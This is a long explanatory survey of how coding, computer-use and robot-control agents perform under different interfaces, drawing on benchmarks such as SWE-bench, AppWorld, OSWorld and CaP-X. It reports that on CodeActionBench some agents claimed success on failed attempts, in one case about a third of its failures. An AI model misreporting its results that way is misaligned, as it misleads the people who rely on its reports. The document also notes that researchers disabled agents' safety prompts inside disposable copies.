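The editing tools in these experiments treat a program as plain text. In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried tools that work with the program's structure instead. Their software parses each file into a syntax tree, in which every class and function is a separate, named part. An agent can then ask for `User.load` and get the whole function without knowing which lines it occupies. To change the function, the agent gives its name and the new code. The editing tool fixes the indentation and rejects any change that would leave the file with a syntax error.

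Kim and colleagues at Amazon added these two tools to SWE-agent and compared them with its text-based tools on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Solved with text tools | Solved with CodeStruct | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +40.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12.1% |
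| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38.1% |

GPT-5-nano improved most because it had often failed to produce any patch. It submitted nothing usable for 233 of the 500 problems with text tools, but only 36 with CodeStruct. It made more editing errors with CodeStruct, 551 instead of 459, but it kept trying. Stronger models made far fewer errors with CodeStruct, and GPT-5's fell from 426 to 52.

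The structured tool for reading code by name mattered more for accuracy than the one for editing it by name. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.8% without the reading tool and to 60.6% without the editing tool, but removing the editing tool raised its cost by 38.7%. In one Django repair, the agent needed 37 steps with both tools, 62 without the editing tool and 145 without the reading tool.

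Several of the accuracy gains are too small to mean much. GPT-5's gain of 1.2 points is six problems out of 500, with one run of each. On a second benchmark of 135 programming-assistance tasks, CodeStruct improved accuracy for all six models, but four of them solved only one more task. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three complete harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The cost savings and GPT-5-nano's improvement are much better evidence for CodeStruct.

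### Whether the two results conflict

Yang, Yu and Desell found that agents could replace text-based tools with a code tool without solving fewer problems, and often save money. Kim and colleagues found that replacing text-based tools with structured ones saved money and sometimes helped agents solve more problems. These findings don't conflict, because the studies compared text-based tools with different alternatives. Neither study compared CodeStruct with a code tool, so we don't know which would work better.

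The effect on accuracy probably depends on the model. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 can repair software through almost any reasonable interface, so their pass rates hardly changed. GPT-5-nano often couldn't get a change into a file, and a better editing tool fixed that. The two smaller Qwen models gained little because, as Kim and colleagues explain, their reasoning limited them, not their tools. Qwen3-Coder fits this pattern less well, since it was already solving 61.2% of the problems and still gained 5 points.

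In other experiments, the benefit of dedicated tools also depended on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that dedicated tools helped models that were bad at shell commands, while models that were good at them did well with a shell alone and cost much less. Xu and colleagues gave three models ten attempts at each of 65 problems. Simple dedicated tools made the weakest model up to 4.7 times as consistent as a shell did, raising its chance of succeeding nine times out of nine from 2.0% to 9.4%. For the two stronger models, the same measure rose by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

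Developers may be able to combine dedicated tools with a code tool by letting the model's code call the functions for reading and editing by name. One program could then find every class with an outdated method and replace the method in each. The model would get loops and filtering from Python, and the syntax check from the editing function. This could avoid much of the awkwardness Claude had with edits, but none of these studies tried it.

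### Why repositories are favourable environments

All of these experiments depended on restoring the original files between runs. Yang, Yu and Desell stored each repository and its supporting software as a read-only layer, with a second layer on top that captured everything the agent wrote. They discarded the upper layer before switching interfaces. The usual command for undoing changes, `git reset`, wasn't enough because it leaves behind new files that an earlier agent created.

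*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a similar arrangement. Each problem runs without network access in a container, a lightweight sandbox with the necessary software already installed. Epoch AI also removes all later history from the repository, since it contains the human programmers' solution. Mini-SWE-agent makes this isolation particularly easy. It runs every command separately, so a developer can send the commands to a container by replacing a single function.

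Copying makes attempts easy to repeat. Xu and colleagues collected 11,700 attempts this way, and the DeepSWE benchmark, according to Epoch AI, runs its full set of tasks four times for each configuration. Within a single attempt, an agent can also make a change, run the tests and undo the change if they fail. From the fifth turn onwards, SWE-agent's most common actions were editing a file and running Python.

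Operations on a repository are also fast. CodeStruct's tools typically took about a fifth of a second or less, while a run of the model took 4 to 12 seconds. Nearly everything an agent needs to know is text that it can read exactly, and the files don't change while the model runs. Tests give a clear result, although a patch can pass them all and still be of no use to the project's maintainers. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues also pointed out that developers can reshape a digital environment to suit a model, whereas a robot's environment imposes hard limits.

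These conditions probably help explain why the interface affected cost so much more than success. If a program is based on a wrong assumption about a repository, the agent can usually discover this within seconds and write another program. Deciding too much in advance then wastes some tokens, but the agent can still solve the task.

The researchers could turn off the permission prompts and safety restrictions in both Claude Code and Codex because anything the agents destroyed was a copy. On a programmer's own computer, the same settings could let one mistaken command delete work that isn't backed up.

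## Everyday computer tasks by clicking, calling or scripting

Everyday computer tasks, such as paying a friend back, returning a shirt or correcting a spreadsheet, rarely come with tests or an easy way to start again. An agent can do them by calling functions that an app offers to other software, by clicking and typing as a person would, or by writing a script that changes files directly. Researchers study these methods in simulated apps and on virtual desktops, which they reset after every attempt.

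### Nine apps and a hundred invented people

AppWorld (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) imitates nine popular apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. The apps hold data for about 100 fictional users in 370,000 database rows, according to *ProST* (2025). The agent writes Python that can call 457 functions, and it has no screen to view. An average task takes about ten calls and 50 lines of code. The Python interpreter keeps its state between turns, and two helper apps supply the user's details and the documentation for the functions (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, 2025).

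AppWorld scores an agent on the final state of the apps, so any sequence of calls that produces the right state is acceptable. According to *HyperAgent* (2026), the tests for each task check whether the requested changes happened, whether anything else changed, and whether the final answer is right when the task requires one. For example, an agent asked to pay Ana $24 fails if it pays her but also pays Ben.

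The 750 tasks come in groups of three variants. The main score is the share of tasks completed, and a stricter score counts a group only if the agent completes all three variants.

### In pieces or all at once

An agent can write its AppWorld code one piece at a time, reading the output of each piece before writing the next, or write a complete program before running anything. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches with GPT-5-mini on the 168 tasks of AppWorld's normal test set. The agent that worked in pieces completed 63.7% of the tasks, and the whole-program agent completed 43.5%. The whole-program agent could reflect on an error and try again, but a program based on a wrong assumption can finish without raising an error.

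The 20-point gap is a rough measure. Jiang and colleagues tested the whole-program agent with one model, only as a baseline for their own method, and reported no result for it on the harder test set.

With parallel function calls, a model can look up ten friends in one turn, but it can't pay them until the next, because each payment needs an identifier that only the lookup returns. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested both function-calling agents and code agents on a harder variant of AppWorld, and a code agent performed best.

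A model that works in pieces can check what it needs to know before it acts, but it doesn't always do so. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label 30 failed attempts by the agent that worked in pieces. In 11, the agent changed something without first getting the information it needed. In another 10, it had the information but acted against it. One user, for example, wanted a payment card deleted from every app, but the agent deleted it from one and never checked whether the others had it.

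A short addition to the prompt told the agent to explore before starting and to inspect contents rather than guess at them. This raised the success rate from 42.0% to 60.4% on the 417 tasks of the challenge set, which need longer sequences of actions and may involve unfamiliar apps. Adding a second agent that examined every proposed change before it ran brought the rate to 62.6%. On the normal set, the instruction to explore didn't help by itself (61.9%, compared with 63.7% without it), while the instruction to inspect contents raised the score to 69.6%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that early exploration can't target the facts a later action will need, and that whatever it finds gets buried under later output.

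### The note about groceries

In one kind of failure that Jiang and colleagues describe, the agent finds a note and writes a program to process it without reading it. Suppose a user writes, "Ask my flatmates on Venmo for what they owe me for groceries. It's in my notes." With simplified function names, a whole-program agent might write:

```python
note = show_note("Groceries")
for line in note.splitlines():
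    name, amount = line.split(": ")
    request_money(name, float(amount))
```

This is a sensible guess at how somebody would write such a note. The actual note is:

```
Ana: 24
Ben: 18
Cleo: 30
Ben paid me in cash on Friday
```

The program sends requests to Ana, Ben and Cleo, then stops with an error at the last line, which has no colon. The agent reads the error, changes the code to skip lines without a colon and runs it again from the start. Each flatmate now has two requests. AppWorld's tests would fail the attempt because the user wanted only two of these six requests, one to Ana and one to Cleo.

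A more careful program would process the whole note before sending any requests, so the odd line would stop it before it did any harm. But it could still misinterpret a note that had the expected format and an unexpected meaning. If the note listed what each flatmate had spent on food for the household, every line would fit the pattern, but the requests would all be wrong.

An agent that works in pieces can print the note first. Having read it, the model needs only this:

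```python
for name, amount in [("Ana", 24), ("Cleo", 30)]:
    request_money(name, amount)
```

The loop hardly matters here, because the model made the difficult decision by reading four lines of English. For a note of 300 lines, it could look at a sample, then write code that handles the usual format and prints every line that doesn't fit before sending any requests. It could also write a program that passes the note to another language model. The decision about Ben would still depend on reading the note, but the program wouldn't have to return to the first model for it.

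### AppWorld scores in 2026

Strong models now complete most AppWorld tasks. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.1% of the normal tasks and 73.4% of the challenge tasks by writing code in pieces without extra components, and 92.3% and 84.2% with their method. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists one system with about 98% on both sets, but that score isn't comparable with the others because the system handles the tasks of a scenario together and debugs its solutions during the test. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of tasks and the first version of GPT-4o solved 27% in the leaderboard runs compiled on Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page.

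Small models have caught up too. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks, rewarding only attempts that passed every test, and its average score on the normal set rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. Part of the result depends on how many turns the model gets. When they raised the trained model's limit from 50 turns to 100 and nearly doubled the amount of text it could hold, its score rose by less than 4 points on the normal set but from 54.6% to 66.1% on the challenge set.

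Chen and colleagues changed AppWorld's tasks so that the agent needs information that isn't in any app and has to consult the user, played by another language model. A user might ask to return "the shirt I bought last week" after buying several, want a larger size that is sold out, or insist on approving the purchase if the price has gone up. The agent usually discovers the problem only after it has started. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of these 516 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. When GPT-5.5 received the user's knowledge at the start, it completed 78.1%, so most of its failures came from having to work out what to ask and when.

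### CoAct-1 on a real desktop

AppWorld provides a function for almost everything a user might want, but desktop programs and websites often don't, so the agent has to use the screen. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks, tests this with real software such as the LibreOffice office suite, the Chrome browser and the image editor GIMP. Each task runs in a virtual machine, and a program checks the result.

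CoAct-1, a system from Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), has three agents. The Orchestrator looks at a screenshot, breaks the task into subtasks and gives each one to the Programmer or the GUI (graphical user interface) Operator. The Programmer writes Python or Bash scripts, reads their output and revises them, for up to 20 rounds. The GUI Operator clicks, scrolls and types, for up to 25 steps. The Orchestrator then receives a summary of the work, and gets a new screenshot only if the GUI Operator did it.

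CoAct-1 solved 60.8% of the tasks, compared with 56.0% for Agent S2.5 and 53.1% for GTA-1, the best agents that only clicked and typed. It averaged 10.15 steps on the tasks it solved, compared with 15.22 for GTA-1. These averages are hard to compare, because a script counts as one step however much it does and each agent solved a different set of tasks. OpenAI's computer-use model, for example, averaged only 6.14 steps, but it solved barely half as many tasks as CoAct-1, presumably the easier ones.

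Song and colleagues provide a better comparison by restricting CoAct-1 itself to scripts or to clicks.

| Applications | Scripts only | Clicks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, slides and documents | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Browser, email and video player | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Image editor and code editor | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
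| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All tasks | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |
| Average steps | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 |

Adding scripts to clicks raised the success rate by 10 points overall and by 21 points for office work, where a short Python program can rewrite a whole column. Scripts saved only about one step, so CoAct-1 must take fewer steps than GTA-1 mostly for other reasons, such as the models or the planning. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether office work improved because many tasks need both clicking and scripting or because the Orchestrator is good at picking the right method for each task.

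Adding scripts made no real difference on the operating system tasks, since the drop from 79.2% to 75.0% is one task out of 24. An agent that only clicks can still open a terminal and type commands, which may be why it did so well on these tasks. Adding a command line doesn't reliably help with the code editor VS Code either. *CUA-Universe* (2026) compares clicks alone with clicks plus a command line on the same OSWorld tasks. In VS Code, two of five models did equally well both ways, and three did slightly worse with the command line.

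### What a click needs and what a script needs

To click a button, an agent takes a screenshot, finds the button, estimates its coordinates, clicks, waits and takes another screenshot to see what happened. The effect of the click depends on things that may have changed since the first screenshot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several, including the window layout, which field is active, the timing and passing notifications. Repeating these steps is also slow. In one set of OSWorld tests, the harness paused for three seconds after every action, so an agent that took 190 actions spent over nine minutes on pauses alone.

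Song and colleagues found that CoAct-1 failed more often on tasks that took more actions. This fits their argument that replacing clicks with scripts leaves fewer chances for error. But difficult tasks also take more actions, and failed runs tend to be long, as they were for SWE-agent.

But an agent that works through the screen can use nearly any software, including an old company program or a shop's website, without help from the people who made it. A script needs something it can work with directly, such as a file in a format that Python can read, a settings file or a function that the program offers to other software. Scripts alone solved 16.2% of the tasks with the browser, email and video player, where much of what the agent needs is on a web page or inside a running program.

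An agent that writes scripts also misses information the screen would have shown. One OSWorld task asks the agent to hide certain folders in VS Code. CoAct-1's Programmer found the right setting but changed it for the current project instead of for the user, and the task failed. VS Code's settings page has separate tabs for the two, so an agent using the menus would at least have seen both options.

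But a screenshot shows only what is on screen at that moment. Song and colleagues describe how the GUI Operator can type a wrong value into a spreadsheet, scroll down and stop. The Orchestrator then receives a screenshot of the lower rows, which look fine. A script that read the whole file would easily find the mistake.

### One file, two versions

Mixing the two methods creates a problem that neither has alone. When a program such as LibreOffice opens a file, it reads the file into memory and shows the user that copy. If a script then changes the file on disk, the copy in memory stays the same.

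Suppose `budget.xlsx` is open in LibreOffice and cell B2 contains 100. The Programmer runs a script that successfully changes the value to 120 in the file on disk. The Orchestrator takes a screenshot, which still shows 100, and may well conclude that the script failed. If it then has the GUI Operator correct cell B3 and save, LibreOffice overwrites the file with its own copy, and B2 goes back to 100. Some programs detect that the file has changed and request confirmation before overwriting it, but then the GUI Operator has to choose between two versions, probably without having been told about the script.

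Conversely, if the GUI Operator has typed a new value but not saved it, a script that reads the file gets the old value and may calculate a total from it.

Song and colleagues noticed during development that the Orchestrator couldn't see the Programmer's changes, so they added a rule to the prompt. After the Programmer modifies a file, the Orchestrator must have the GUI Operator reopen it and then check the result in a screenshot. This works if nobody saves the old copy before the file is reopened. Saving and closing the file before the script runs would be safer, but the extra clicks would offset some of the work the script avoids.

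A coordinator with two ways of acting also has two sources of information, and the underlying difficulty is knowing which is current. When a screenshot and a file don't match, the coordinator can't resolve the mismatch by looking at the same window again.

### OSWorld and mixed agents now

OSWorld's original tasks are no longer very difficult. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). *OSWorld 2.0* therefore introduces 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the old ones. In a typical task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a company's guidelines, matching receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, and finding an employee's details in an earlier report.

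When the benchmark was released in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the new tasks. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 35.2% by October with Microsoft's Hybrid Computer Use (HCU) interface. The two results come from slightly different releases of the benchmark. Scores that give partial credit are much higher, at 72.1% for Opus 5 and 72.4% for GPT-6 Astra, both using HCU, because agents often do most of a task but miss something.

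HCU uses one model instead of a separate Orchestrator, Programmer and GUI Operator. At each step, the model chooses between code, the screen and the accessibility data that programs supply to screen readers for blind users. These data list the buttons and fields in a window by name, with their current values, so an agent can press "Submit" without working out where it is if the program's developers have labelled it properly. *OS-Helix* (2026) also gives one model both kinds of action, but trains it to combine them.

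An HCU action can contain several operations with waits between them. For example, the model might write a batch that ticks a box, waits until the box's state changes to ticked, and then presses a button. If the wait times out, the batch stops and the model gets a report of how far it got. Such a batch is a small program with its own check, which suits a screen well because a click can be delivered and still have no effect.

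HCU also guards against clicks based on an outdated screenshot. Just before a click, it compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the model's last screenshot. If a dialog box has opened since then, HCU blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. This check wouldn't protect `budget.xlsx`, because the windows would match the last screenshot and LibreOffice really would be displaying 100.

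There is good evidence that mixing helps, but the effect is modest. With its ordinary computer-use loop, Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, about four fewer tasks than with HCU, and cost $28.43 per task instead of $22.67. A test on the original OSWorld with GPT-5.4 suggests that accessibility data matter more than screenshots. Removing the accessibility data lowered the score from 65.6% to 62.8%, while removing screenshots left it essentially unchanged at 66.1%, though the agent needed 12% more steps. None of these tests removed the code tools.

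Models that can choose how to operate a computer make very different choices. Among HCU's accessibility and screen operations, GPT-5.4 used accessibility for 80%, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94%. Agents may rely more on commands in longer tasks. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), command-line actions make up 40.7% of one agent's actions on the corrected version of the original OSWorld benchmark and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks.

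XLANG Lab found a similar contrast between two models. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct calls to services, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with structured data and worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen during the task. It scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. With one run of each model, these differences could reflect the models' general abilities as much as their methods.

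In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working. During the expense claim, for example, a new email arrives that changes what the agent should submit. A script that collected the receipts at the start and filed the claim at the end would miss the email, and so would an agent with the expense form open on the screen, unless it went back to the inbox. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned nearly the same partial scores on these tasks, about 45% and 46%, although one spends more time on the screen than the other.

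## Programs that control robot arms and game characters

Since 2022, researchers have had language models write robot programs, mostly for arms that pick things up from a table. One difficulty is that a robot can disturb the objects it is working with, for instance when a cup slides as the fingers touch it. An agent that handles expenses can miss a new email, but the emails it has already read stay the same.

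### Moving a block to the right

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used a code-writing model from OpenAI to control robots at Google. Their prompts contained a few example commands, each followed by matching Python code, and the model wrote similar code for new commands. One command was to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, for as long as it was to the left of a blue bowl. The model wrote a loop equivalent to this one:

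```python
while x_position("red block") < x_position("blue bowl"):
    new_place = position("red block") + [0.05, 0]
    put_first_on_second("red block", new_place)
```

The first line compares how far to the right the block and the bowl are. It gets their positions from an object detector, a separate neural network that finds named objects in a camera image. The second line adds 5 cm to the block's position. The third calls a primitive that picks up the block and puts it down at the new position. Python then goes back to the first line and checks both positions again.

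Suppose the block starts 18 cm to the left of the bowl. If every move were exactly 5 cm, four would be enough. If each move falls 1 cm short, the loop makes a fifth. A program that had calculated at the start that it needed four moves would leave the block 2 cm short of the bowl.

A much faster loop runs inside the third line. While the arm moves, its motor controller compares each joint's measured position with the intended one and adjusts the motors, typically hundreds of times a second. The model doesn't write this loop. In the generated program, picking up the block and putting it down is a single action.

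Other problems would need the model to decide what to do next. If the gripper can't hold the block, the block never moves and the program repeats forever. The model might try a different grip or ask the user for help, but it can't do either until the program stops and the harness returns a result. Limiting the program to ten attempts would at least make it stop.

Liang and colleagues compared their method in simulation with CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar tasks with many steps, generated code succeeded 97.2% of the time and CLIPort 78.8%. On familiar tasks that required precise geometry, CLIPort did better, with a success rate of 97.3% against 89.3% for generated code. With new instructions and new objects or places, generated code succeeded on 80.0% of the tasks with many steps and 62.0% of the geometric ones, while CLIPort almost never succeeded.

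### Saving programs as new actions

The model in Code as Policies could also write programs that called functions that didn't exist yet. For example, it wrote a program that called `stack_objs_in_order`, then responded to a second request by writing that function as a short loop that calls `put_first_on_second`. On 37 robot-programming problems, the best model solved 95% when it could split its code into new functions this way and 81% when it had to write everything in one piece.

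Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved programs so that later ones could call them. GPT-4 wrote a program for a task, and a second instance of GPT-4, acting as a critic, judged whether it had worked. If so, Voyager added the program to a growing library, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*. For example, if the library has a program for making a stone pickaxe, a program for mining iron can call it in one line, so dozens of game actions become a single new action.

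In Voyager's ablations, which removed one component at a time, the agent without the library stopped making much progress late in the game, and the agent without the critic found far fewer kinds of item. The critic matters because a program saved by mistake can break every later program that calls it. These results are for the 2023 version of GPT-4, in a game whose software can report exactly what the character is carrying.

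Evidence from 2026 on whether saved programs help robots is mixed. Li and colleagues report that ASPIRE, which builds a library of robot skills, succeeded at 30.5% of a set of long tasks when it had a library from 90 other tasks, and at 4.7% when its library was empty. ASPIRE couldn't debug its programs during this test. In another study, called JustRUA, a library that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself did not clearly improve the results. Saved programs probably help less when a model can quickly write and correct new ones.

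### CaP-X

A primitive such as `put_first_on_second` already handles much of the difficult work, including choosing where to grip and planning the arm's path. Code as Policies therefore leaves unclear how much of the success came from the model and how much from the people who wrote the primitives. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 12 models the same tasks with different primitives. The strongest models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

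The seven simulated tasks included stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, fitting a nut over a peg and passing an object from one arm to the other. With high-level primitives, picking up a cube takes three lines:

```python
position, rotation = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
goto_pose(position, rotation, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
```

With low-level primitives, the program has to find the cube's pixels in the camera image and combine them with distance measurements. It then has to get a list of possible grips from a planner, pick one, and convert it from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. Finally, it has to calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper there and move the joints. Fu, Yu and colleagues made eight tiers by combining the two kinds of primitives with different kinds of feedback.

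| Tier | Turns | Primitives | Information about the scene and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator |
| S2 | One | High-level | Estimates from camera data |
| S3 | One | Low-level, with examples of use | Estimates from camera data |
| S4 | One | Low-level, without examples | Estimates from camera data |
| M1 | Several | High-level | As S2, plus printed output and error messages |
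| M2 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus camera images |
| M3 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Several | Low-level, with examples of use | As M3 |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, partly because some of the low-level programs didn't run. Other programs ran without errors but failed at the task.

Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote scripts with the same primitives. Their scripts succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model matched that in one pass. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could run and debug their scripts before the test. The average also seems to leave out one task, taking one cube off another and stacking them again. Chu, Barr and colleagues' *OpenRUA* (2026) gives the human script's success rate on that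 task as only 47%, and including it lowers the human average to 82.6%.

Several turns of feedback from printed output and error messages improved results for most models. Adding camera images made results worse than with text alone, perhaps because the models had little training in combining code with pictures of physical tasks. Results were best when a separate vision model compared the images from before and after each program ran and described the difference in words.

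Fu, Yu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, an agent that used low-level primitives, written descriptions of changes, and nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. On each turn, it generated nine candidate programs and combined them into one. It matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks, but it passed an object between two arms in only 20% of trials and never fitted the nut over the peg.

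### Why feedback can make up for simpler primitives

Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level primitives and several turns (M4) than with high-level primitives and one turn (S2), and about as well as with high-level primitives and several turns (M3). One reason is that high-level primitives are useful mainly because their designers have already made and corrected the usual mistakes, and a model that can test its own code can do some of this itself.

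In one trial of the restacking task, the model used `sample_grasp_pose` to choose a grip on a red cube. The function returned a point close to the base of the robot, about 65 cm from where the object detector had placed the cube. The first program sent the arm there anyway. On the next turn, the model compared the two positions in the printed output and added a check:

```python
if np.linalg.norm(red_grasp_pos) < 0.2:
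    red_grasp_pos = red_pos.copy()
```

If the suggested grip is within 20 cm of the robot's base, the program now uses the detected position of the cube instead. But the model couldn't inspect or repair the fault inside `sample_grasp_pose`. With low-level primitives, it can change the faulty step directly. In another trial, a model with low-level primitives decided that gripping from above was safer for an object on a table. Its program went through the planner's suggested grips from best to worst and took the first that pointed steeply downwards.

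Low-level primitives therefore let a program do more, but they also give the model more chances to make a mistake. When the model writes a program in one pass, the harm from mistakes outweighs the benefit of the extra freedom. Feedback can reverse this, although Fu, Yu and colleagues report the full comparison only for Gemini 3 Pro. The simulator was never reset during a trial, so a model had to recover from whatever its last program had done, such as knocking over a can.

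By October 2026, stronger models needed very little help from ready-made primitives. Chu and colleagues gave Claude Code a terminal, the documentation for ROS 2 (the standard software for sensors and motors on research robots) and a few starter scripts. With Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 99.0% of trials on the seven CaP-X tasks, including every trial with the nut and peg. It wrote its own motion-control code in about 96% of episodes, and in about half it wrote programs that adjusted the motion in response to sensor readings.

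Weaker models still depend on their primitives. On long tasks from another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24.0% of the time in the same harness, compared with 72.5% for Opus 5. Li and colleagues cite a similar result from Embodied Skill Bench, where a library of ready-made skills raised a weak model's score from 11% to 63%. Restricting the strongest model to such skills lowered its score from 92% to 61%.

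### Two arms and no object detector

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the object detector, grip planner and depth camera. An agent gets ordinary color images from a simulated two-armed robot and has to pick out points in them, estimate where those points are in space and decide where to grip. The agent can call the robot's functions directly or combine them in Python programs. The 25 tasks include handing over objects, using tools, stacking, and moving objects with hinged or sliding parts.

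Lyu and colleagues ran nine combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. The table shows the three best.

| Agent | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 73.3% | 22 of 25 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 49.3% | 19 of 25 | 13 of 38 |
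| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 45.3% | 14 of 25 | 11 of 41 |

Opus 5 scored 99.0% in OpenRUA, so it can clearly control a robot. CodeActionBench has different tasks, but its lack of a depth camera must also matter. A program can measure the distance to a cup with a depth camera, but there the agent has to work it out from two views or an assumption, such as that the cup is on the table.

In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, Lyu and colleagues found no evidence that the gripper had reached the right area. In 77, it got there but never had control of the object. In another 122, the robot got further but either didn't finish a required step or lost its progress, for instance by dropping the object. The three best agents had more trouble with these later stages than with reaching the right area.

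An arm can also carry out every command exactly and still fail without an error message. If the agent has misjudged a cup's position by 3 cm, the gripper closes in the wrong place. In CodeActionBench, a hidden program judges the final result, so the agent has to decide whether it has finished. In the benchmark's own harness, Opus 5 wrongly claimed success in about a third of its failures.

### Stopping at the first failed call

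A harness can at least make sure that a program doesn't continue after a failure that the robot does detect. In Cai, Kamijo and colleagues' *MoCaP* (2026), GPT-5.6 writes short programs for a real robot with wheels and two arms. With simplified function names, a program for picking up a cup might be:

```python
drive_to("cup")
prepare_arm("cup")
grasp("cup")
```

In ordinary Python, if `prepare_arm` returned "no reachable grip" and nobody had written code to check for it, the program would go on to `grasp`. In MoCaP, the model still plans several steps ahead, but a failed call stops the rest of the program. The model then receives the reason for the failure and a fresh observation, and can write a new program that drives the robot to the other side of the table.

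MoCaP also repeats checks when nothing has failed. Before moving the base, it calculates which grips would be possible from the new position. After the move, it repeats the calculation with new camera data, because the wheels may not have stopped exactly where intended. If the robot's heading is one degree off from the value the program uses, an object 70 cm away appears to be 1.2 cm from its true position, which can be enough for a finger to hit the side of a cup.

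With MoCaP, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts at each of two tasks in a real indoor environment, while an approach based on CaP-X never succeeded. The improvement came from both the interruption rule and videos that people had recorded with camera glasses during everyday activities. The videos showed where objects were and where people stood to reach them. From one awkward starting place, the robot found a position within reach of the object in all five trials with this information and in none of five without it.

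### Contact, slip, sight and delay

An arm moving through empty air needs only a list of positions, but pushing a peg into a hole also requires control of force. A simple model treats the arm as a spring that pushes with force F = k × d, where k is the stiffness and d is the distance between the arm's actual position and the position its controller is aiming for. If the program's estimate of the hole's position is 2 mm off and the rim blocks the peg, an arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre pushes sideways with 10 newtons and may jam. At 500 newtons per metre, it pushes with 1 newton, and the peg is more likely to slide in.

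A program whose only movement primitive is "go to this position" can't specify how stiff the arm should be, however good the model is. GenCHiP (2024) let generated programs set the stiffness and gave them estimates of the objects' positions. It reports results more than three times as good on one set of precise contact tasks and four times as good on another, compared with primitives that had no stiffness setting.

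A program's success also depends on the robot's sensors. In a study called FORCA, Claude Fable 5 wrote programs for a real arm with and without force measurements. With the measurements, the programs opened a drawer in ten of ten trials rather than four, and turned a door handle in ten of ten rather than one. The choice of model matters too. ASPIRE's success at fitting the nut rose from 9% to 98% when its developers replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 and kept the robot's functions unchanged, although Fu, Yu and colleagues had described programs as brittle for tasks like insertion and pouring. So a poor result on a contact task may come from the model, the sensors or the robot's functions.

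When an object slips, a program can recover by itself only if it includes code for that case. In one CaP-X trial, a program measured a cube's height to check whether the gripper had lifted it, and tried again if it was still on the table. VLCP, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, also let the model rewrite its program during an attempt. On 57 simulated tasks, VLCP succeeded 35.1% of the time with rewriting and 3.5% of the time with one program per attempt. The programs read new sensor data at every control step in both conditions, but this helped little when the program had the wrong plan.

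A robot's camera shows only part of the scene, especially when the arm blocks the view. In one simulated task, a robot had to find a radio and pick it up, but the radio could disappear from view if the robot drove too close. CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view and succeeded in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for a human-written program and 24% for a model that wrote its program in one pass.

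This checking takes time. CaP-Agent0 took a median of 845 seconds, about 14 minutes, per episode on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. OpenRUA's simulator pauses while the model generates its response. A real arm can often hold still for a minute, but a drone has to keep flying, and an arm pouring coffee can't keep pouring while the model works out whether the cup is full.

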